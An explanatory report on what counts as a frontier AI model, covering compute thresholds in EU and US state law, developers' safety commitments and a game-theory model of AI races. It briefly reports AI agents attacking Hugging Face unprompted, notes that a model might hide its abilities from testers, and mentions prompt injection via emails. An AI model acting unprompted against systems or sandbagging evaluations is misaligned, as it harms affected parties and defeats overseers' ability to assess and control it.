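# Frontier AI models and their developers' safety commitments

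## What a frontier model is, and what a safety commitment is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. The companies that train such models, called frontier developers, publish safety commitments, which are public promises about how they will test, protect, release or withhold their models. Many of these promises cover only frontier models, so readers need to know which models count as frontier models to judge a promise. Since 2023, people have used the word "frontier" in two ways.

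Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the lead in December 2026, but their order can change within weeks. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs rival models through the same tests, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. By 17 November Opus 5.5 had dropped to fourth, even though its score had risen from 58 to 59. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was now first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

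A model's ranking also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, but rated it poorly at software engineering. In the October index, no model led all nine tests. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best result on one, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best on another, although its overall score of 46 was twelve points below that of Opus 5.5.

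### From training to release

All of these are foundation models, meaning models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. A program that only composes music or only forecasts the weather does not qualify, however good it is.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text and computer code. What it learns is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from this later stage, as does much of its tendency to follow or decline instructions. Anyone with a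 copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and train it further without its developer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Toner and Fist, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explain that compute is an appealing measure because, for a given type of model, it correlates closely with ability, and outsiders can define and verify it fairly easily. They also expected developers to find creative ways of counting compute if heavy duties depended on the number. They compare this to American banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into small ones.

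A developer does not have to release a finished model to the public. It can use the model inside the company, for instance to write code or do research, and may do so for months before anyone outside sees it. It can then give access to chosen customers, sell access to everyone through an app or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Only publishing the weights is irreversible. A promise about "release" may not cover internal use, and this gap matters because thieves can steal a model before its release as well as after.

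Before releasing a trained model, developers evaluate its capabilities and add safeguards. A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a given dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Safeguards are measures that make misuse, theft or unwanted behaviour less likely. Anthropic's current products illustrate the difference. The company offers one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reports that Mythos comes without those safeguards. Any dangerous ability lies in the weights that both products share, so testing Fable alone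 would show how well the safeguards work but could miss what the underlying model can do.

### Where the term came from

The word "frontier" was already in use in spring 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues applied it in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* to models that were about as capable as the best existing ones, or more capable, but different from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented force, and evading human control.

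The definition uses the word "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted duties to begin before anyone knew whether a model had such capabilities. They did not think any model then on the market had them, but a duty to test is of little use if it starts only after the test. They deliberately left out narrow systems because they thought more targeted rules would suit them, even though a drug-discovery program had already proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them known chemical weapons.

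Governments mostly regulate AI according to where people use it, such as in policing or power grids. The paper argues that these models need special treatment because of three problems.

Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as compute and data grow, but particular skills can appear rather suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give examples that include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Critics had argued that these jumps only reflect strict scoring, because steady progress looks sudden if a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Anderljung and colleagues replied that strict scoring often measures what people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They also observed that users kept finding abilities in models after release, by asking for step-by-step reasoning, connecting search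 engines and calculators, or training the model further on special data. Whether or not the jumps are real, an evaluation on launch day therefore captures only part of what a model will be able to do a year later.

A model in use is also hard to secure against misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get round the refusals. Attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. A request often doesn't reveal its purpose, because a company and a propagandist can ask for the same copywriting, so almost any block on bad uses also obstructs good ones. Anthropic openly accepts this tradeoff with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the system passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude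 Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the risky ones. A biologist with an honest question may get the weaker model too, and the separate access programme for Mythos exists partly for such people.

Capabilities can also spread beyond a model's developer. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost very little, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. The next month, a Stanford team spent under $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. But in October 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the best models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32 on its index, 26 points behind the leader. That gap is somewhat reassuring about the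 pace of spread, but a model far behind the leaders can still be dangerous if it reaches the level at which people first worried about them.

These problems make each other worse. If a developer releases a model without knowing it has a dangerous ability, and the weights then get out, the developer cannot fix the copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that oversight has to start during development and doubted that the industry's own rules would be enough.

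Some of the paper's authors worked for the companies in question. Of the six lead authors, Joslyn Barnhart was at Google DeepMind and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe were at OpenAI. The other eighteen authors included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. According to a note in the paper, authorship does not imply endorsement by an employer. OpenAI staff were proposing that a public authority have the power to sanction companies like OpenAI, which would be an unlikely opening proposal from a lobbyist. But the paper also considered licences for frontier models, and licences can protect the firms that already hold them. The authors listed that risk, along with the risk that industry expertise would bias the rules towards industry.

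On 26 July 2023, twenty days after the paper appeared, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up to support safety research, share good practice and exchange information with governments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum says that it does not lobby and that it is funded by fees from its member companies, which leaves open how independent its advice is.

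OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the joint announcement by the Forum's founders, defines frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition does not mention danger. Read strictly, it would exclude a model as soon as a better one came out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now uses a looser definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for a year or more. The Forum explains that it wanted more companies to qualify.

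### At the leading edge, or capable enough to be dangerous

By the end of that summer, "frontier" could mean a model at the leading edge now, or a model above some level of risk. Toner and Fist drew this distinction after a series of workshops with academics, civil society and industry. They also divided the leading-edge sense into a "thin" frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented abilities or scale, and a "thicker" one, which also includes models somewhat behind. The risk-based sense fits the reason for regulating, but they noted that it fits the ordinary meaning of the word badly, because over time it will include models far behind the state of the art.

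They favored the leading-edge definition, at least for a first round of rules, arguing that governments know least about the newest models. (Toner was then an unpaid member of OpenAI's non-profit board, and staff from OpenAI and Microsoft had been technical contributors to the workshops.) Some of Anderljung's co-authors also preferred the leading-edge definition, because a definition based on danger requires someone to assess a model's danger before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

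Claude Fable 5 and its twin Mythos 5 show that a model can leave the thin frontier and still be capable enough to need special safeguards. At their release in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model beat its OpenAI and Google DeepMind competitors on every benchmark, which put it at the leading edge. Anthropic also judged it capable enough in cybersecurity and biology to need special safeguards. By 1 September the company had a successor, version 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called its most capable model to date. Opus 5.5 had overtaken version 5.1 by October, and version 5.2 arrived in November. The June model had left the thin frontier within three months, but its capabilities had not changed, and in December it would still be just as useful to someone who wanted help with a cyberattack.

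The Forum's wording would keep the June model on the frontier longer, until about September 2027 at the latest, when version 5.1 will have been available for a year. A change in the world around it could take it out of the dangerous class. Anderljung and colleagues expected the threshold for danger to move as society's defences improved. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, is less dangerous once somebody has fixed those flaws.

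The difference affects what a promise covers. If a company pledges to guard its "frontier models" and means those at the leading edge, it could remove the safeguards from last year's model without breaking its word. A pledge based on a level of dangerous ability would still apply to that model. This report uses "frontier model" in the leading-edge sense and means the thicker frontier.

### The forms a commitment takes

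In a typical safety commitment, a developer states what it will do depending on what it finds when it assesses a model's risks. Anderljung and colleagues outlined this pattern in a 2023 paper. If the developer finds no severe risks, it releases the model freely. If it finds severe risks but also safe uses, it releases the model with strong safeguards. If it cannot reduce the risk with enough confidence, it does not release the model, guards the weights against theft and considers deleting them. The paper's example of this last case is an assistant that could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID and order its manufacture without help. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

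Developers' public safety commitments take three forms. The most detailed is usually a company's own safety framework, a published document in which the company lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company also judges whether it has followed the framework, and can change it. Toner and Fist worried about developers "grading their own homework", but they also thought this approach could be useful while the science of testing was young. In their view, governments could first require companies to report the evaluations they already ran, and later turn the better ones into rules.

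A joint pledge is a voluntary text that several developers sign, usually at a government's invitation. No single signatory can quietly change the wording. But the wording has to suit all of them, and a company that breaks the pledge normally faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

A legal duty binds every developer within its scope, including those that never promised anything, and a public authority can punish a breach. Its scope therefore has to be more precise than that of the other two. A company can write "our most capable models" in a framework without defining the phrase, but a developer that could be fined has to be able to work out in advance whether the law covers its next model. For that reason, legislators have mostly used a numerical threshold, usually an amount of training compute.

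## How to tell whether a given model counts as frontier

Whether a law treats a model as frontier depends mostly on how much compute was used to train it, so the first step is to estimate that amount and compare it with each law's threshold. As of December 2026, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, in California, New York and Illinois. If the model is above the state threshold, the next step is to check its developer's revenue, because the heaviest duties apply only to large companies. The last step is to look at what the model can do, since a very capable model may be below both thresholds.

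### Estimating training compute

For language models of the usual design, a short formula gives a reasonable estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

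N counts only active parameters because many recent models use a small fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters might use 50 billion per token, so putting the full trillion into the formula would give an answer twenty times too high.

The European Commission uses the same relationship in its guidelines on general-purpose models. It describes training compute as proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, according to Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who wrote about legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital.

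Here are three invented models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Over 10^25? | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized | 200 billion | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled | 20 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | No | No |

For the mid-sized model, multiplying 200 billion (2 × 10^11) by 20 trillion (2 × 10^13) gives 4 × 10^24, and six times that is 2.4 × 10^25.

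Distillation means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. If the small model's own training took a hundredth of the compute, it falls below both compute thresholds, even if it does most tasks nearly as well as the larger model.

Companies often keep N and D secret, but an outsider can still estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the training run. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40% of that for 100 days, the total is about 7 × 10^25 operations. Some of those inputs will be guesses too, so an estimate close to a line is weak evidence of which side the model is on. For example, with 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the large model would come to 9.6 × 10^25, just under the American line.

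### Where each law draws the line

The American state laws share one definition of a frontier model. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines it as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Under the law, a foundation model has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses.

The first version of New York's law set a $100 million minimum for compute costs and covered distilled models, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), dropped both features. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now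 has California's wording, as does Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The online Illinois text may show the threshold as "1026" operations instead of 10^26 because the page has lost the superscript.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Maldonado notes that no model on the market had met it then, and that xAI's Grok 3 became the first to reach it in February 2025. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. President Trump has since revoked the order, and the state laws kept only the 10^26 threshold.

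The European Union's AI Act has a more flexible test. A general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's top category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the compute threshold to this category. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the criteria for that decision, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

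So the mid-sized model in the table is presumed to be a systemic-risk model in the EU but does not count as a frontier model in California. The distilled model is outside all three state laws, but the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model.

Europe also has a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Lenhart and colleagues quote the Commission's guidelines, which set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, images or video. The Commission chose that figure because a one-billion-parameter model typically needs about that much compute if it learns from plenty of data. By the 6ND formula, such a model would have trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is only indicative, and a music generator above it would normally still be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

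### Training after the original run

All three state laws count the computing power used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material modification.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 750 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 operations, which is under the American threshold. The developer then runs reinforcement learning on another 4 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts at tasks. This adds 1.8 × 10^25, for a total of 1.08 × 10^26, and the model is now a frontier model. Generating the attempts takes about two further operations per parameter per token, which would bring the total to 1.14 × 10^26. None of the three definitions specifies whether those operations count. Including them makes no difference here, but it could for a model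 nearer the threshold.

A model can therefore cross the threshold months after its release if its developer keeps improving it. In California and New York, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has started training a model and intends to use enough compute, even if the run is unfinished. Europe also counts later work, and Recital 111 in the AI Act's explanatory introduction includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total.

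The American wording is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a small firm downloads weights that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to produce and trains them with another 2 × 10^25. The resulting model seems to qualify as a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the small firm used only a fraction of the total. It probably isn't a frontier developer, and the original company never made a model above the threshold. An amendment before the Illinois General Assembly in May 2026 addressed modified models. The original developer would not have been responsible for a version made by someone else, and whoever made that version would have counted as a frontier developer only if they met the definition for it. The enacted definition leaves this out.

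### The developer's revenue

A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer whatever its size. Under the state laws, it is a *large* frontier developer only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework. The sponsors of SB 53 originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

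Revenue is an odd way to measure an AI company. If a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold $40 million of services a year trained the large model in the table, it would not be a large frontier developer. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales that trained the same model would be one, because all of its revenue counts, not only what it earns from AI.

Two proposals in Congress would treat these companies differently. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, described in Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold and largely follows the state definition of a large frontier developer. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it adds a revenue minimum of $50 million for *any* frontier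 developer, so the start-up probably wouldn't be covered at all.

In July, Obernolte introduced a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a large frontier developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over the previous 36 months. The start-up would now count as large if it had spent $2 billion on AI in that time, while the supermarket chain would not if it had spent only $600 million. This seems a better measure of who is building advanced AI, although a company with huge investments and almost no sales would still not count as large. The bill also has a "very large" tier for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

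Neither proposal was close to becoming law in the autumn. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

| Law or proposal | Compute line | Other tests | Who can change the line |
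|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate models below the line | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for a large developer | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 |
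| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | $50 million revenue for any developer, $500 million for a large one | Congress, with yearly advice from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending for a large developer | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

A White House executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the order left the choice of compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency.

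### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators use the number of operations as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be because, as Toner and Fist noted, it tracks ability and outsiders can verify it. They also use it because developers, who plan training runs and buy or rent the chips in advance, can estimate the total before they start and find out early whether a law will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares compute with two other simple measures, the number of parameters and the size of the training data. Compute is often considered the best of the three, partly because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate.

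A compute threshold is also a rough test of a developer's wealth. Lenhart and colleagues suggest that the Commission may have wanted to reach the best-resourced firms, which can afford to train, refine and deploy a model. A university laboratory can tell without legal advice that it has not used 10^26 FLOP.

### What a compute line misses

A compute threshold can be too high to catch some capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a model as capable as the large one in the table would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year later, which is below the American threshold. Distillation can also bring a capable model under the threshold, and Maldonado mentions several other methods, including pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a finished model.

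A lot of recent progress has also come from compute that a model uses after training, when it answers questions. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better when it has longer to work. Training compute doesn't include those steps, but it does reflect part of this progress, because models learn to reason well largely through reinforcement learning, which counts as training. Still, a user with a large budget can get more out of a model than its training compute would suggest.

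These gaps are widest for distilled models. A company with one model over the threshold is a frontier developer, but it only has to have a safety framework for its *frontier models*. A distilled version of its best model could be outside the framework even though it does nearly the same things. California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, writing in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

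The threshold can also be too low, or become too low over time. In mid-2026 only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, projected that about 30 models would exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives Epoch AI's 2030 figure as 239. Maldonado considers this a serious flaw, because a rule meant for a few exceptional systems would impose the cost of audits and reports on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

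The projection alone doesn't support that conclusion. Epoch AI was counting models, and one company may release many, so the number of large frontier developers could grow much more slowly. It also isn't clear that 200 models would be too many. A model that crosses 10^26 in 2030 will probably be well behind the leaders, but better methods may make it more capable than the models that worry people now. The threshold will certainly cover too many models if "frontier" means at the leading edge, but the law might be right to cover all of them if it means capable enough to be dangerous.

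### Defining the frontier by capability

Maldonado and Sexton both want to define frontier models by what they can do. Maldonado would have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to consult industry, write a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, and update it regularly. Sexton also wants the federal government to set the definition, so that companies would face a single national standard.

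California came close to adopting a test that combined compute and capability in 2024. The version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, that the state senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As methods improved, this second criterion would have covered powerful models that used less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed that criterion and added a requirement that training cost over $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

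The main difficulty with a capability test, raised by some of Anderljung's co-authors, is that nobody knows whether the rules apply to a model until someone has assessed it. Lenhart and colleagues add that a company might test badly, by accident or to avoid regulation, and that a model might hide its abilities from its testers. An outside body could run the tests, but it would need access to unreleased models, including those that companies never intend to release.

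Somebody also has to decide how capable a model must be to count as frontier. Sexton's May 2026 list of frontier models included one from each of seven companies, among them Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4, but set no minimum score. A journalist can use a list like that, but a company facing a fine would want to know why it was included. An American agency that wrote a capability test would also have to defend it in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes as they once did, and that an agency's definition can be challenged in ways that a definition passed by Congress could not.

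Maldonado's version has a further problem. It is meant to pick out models with dangerous abilities and also to keep the category small, but it can do both only while few models are dangerous. If cheap models become able to help someone build a biological weapon, a definition based on risk has to include many of them.

The European approach seems the most sensible one available. Compute gives developers early notice that a model may be covered, and evidence about capability can then move the model into or out of the category. Its weakness is that a dangerous model below the compute threshold is covered only if the Commission notices it and acts. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much less discretion. The official in charge would have to take account of advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only *raise* the thresholds. That would help if cheaper chips brought too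 many harmless models over the thresholds, but not if a dangerous model needed less compute, which better algorithms make more likely.

California's Department of Technology must give its first advice on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The advice is meant to keep the definitions focused on models at the frontier, but it also has to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria, while a capability test does badly on most of them.

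## Why companies that build the most capable models also promise safety

Several frontier developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic's came first, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. All three were also spending heavily to build the models they warned about. People inside and outside the industry have suggested five motives for doing both. One company may act on all five, but each would lead to different behaviour.

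| Explanation | Who holds it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The company believes in the danger | Founders and many researchers | It accepts real costs, even where outsiders wouldn't notice |
| Careful developers should be at the frontier | Anthropic, and OpenAI in its charter | It keeps up with its rivals and rarely slows down alone |
| Rivals and lawmakers will copy good rules | Anthropic | It publishes its methods and supports laws that bind everyone |
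| Promises forestall or shape regulation | Critics in government, investment and academia | It backs rules it already meets and resists stricter ones |
| Promises reassure staff, customers and investors | Critics, and partly Anthropic's own chief executive | It promises most when it is hiring, selling or raising money |

### Belief in the danger

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Two months later, at the launch of the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that companies creating AI had a responsibility to ensure that it "remains under human control".

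Such statements are easy to make, so what people did before they had anything to sell is better evidence. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so it could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon said they supported slowing down, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

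Employees have less reason than executives to polish a company's image, although many own shares. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier development (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the possibility that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). He left two months before the company sold shares to the public.

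So the belief seems sincere, at least among many of the people who do the work. But it doesn't explain why they build the models, because Coxon shared the belief and concluded that Anthropic should stop.

### The case for being at the frontier

OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the effects of advanced AI, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. It also expressed concern about a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions".

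*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of the argument at length. It is roughly that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not any one of them takes part. How dangerous it is depends on how its builders train, test and guard it, and a careful company at the frontier can develop better methods and get others to adopt them. Anthropic therefore concludes that the world is safer with such a company in the race than without it.

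Amodei calls getting others to adopt good practices a "race to the top", and gives recruiting as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. On this account, reassuring staff and customers is part of the safety strategy, because it gives companies an incentive to behave well.

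When Anthropic (2026) replaced its safety framework in February 2026, it reviewed how well the old one had worked. It credited the framework with pushing its staff to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require such documents.

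The timing fits the theory, but the British government was also pressing companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic was not the only influence. Rivals that adopt safeguards because Anthropic did may also drop them when it does. That same February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not.

Anthropic admitted to failures too. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence on biological risk was unclear, and unclear evidence will rarely persuade a competitor to give up revenue. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were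 ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. One concerns Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled that one better. In a footnote to the November essay, he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. This claim is weaker than the original comment and leaves room for a careful company to let someone else go first.

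### How a race wears down safety

Even a company that fully believes its own warnings about AI's dangers has to compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition affects safety.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

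A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains about *se*ε/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now has a riskier AI, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

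s = µ/(en)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ and *e* both equal to 1. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team chose total safety while the other stayed at 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning would fall from one half to one eighth, but the chance of disaster would fall only to about 44%, because the other team would usually win. If both chose total safety, there would be no disaster and each would still win half the time, so each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But once they had agreed to this, either team could gain by lowering its safety level.

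Developers face a collective action problem because each would accept a limit that bound everyone but would be at a disadvantage if it accepted the limit alone. This helps explain why developers that promise safety so often ask for rules that would also cover their rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

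| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. A team in a crowded race has a small chance of winning, so it loses little by making its own AI riskier. Lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 reduces the 60% in the table to 20%.

In the model, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close can't take many precautions without risking its lead.

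Extra teams reduce the danger, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. Going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3% when µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when µ and enmity are both low.

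People seem to behave somewhat in line with the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. This is modest support, because a laboratory game has much lower stakes than a company's decisions.

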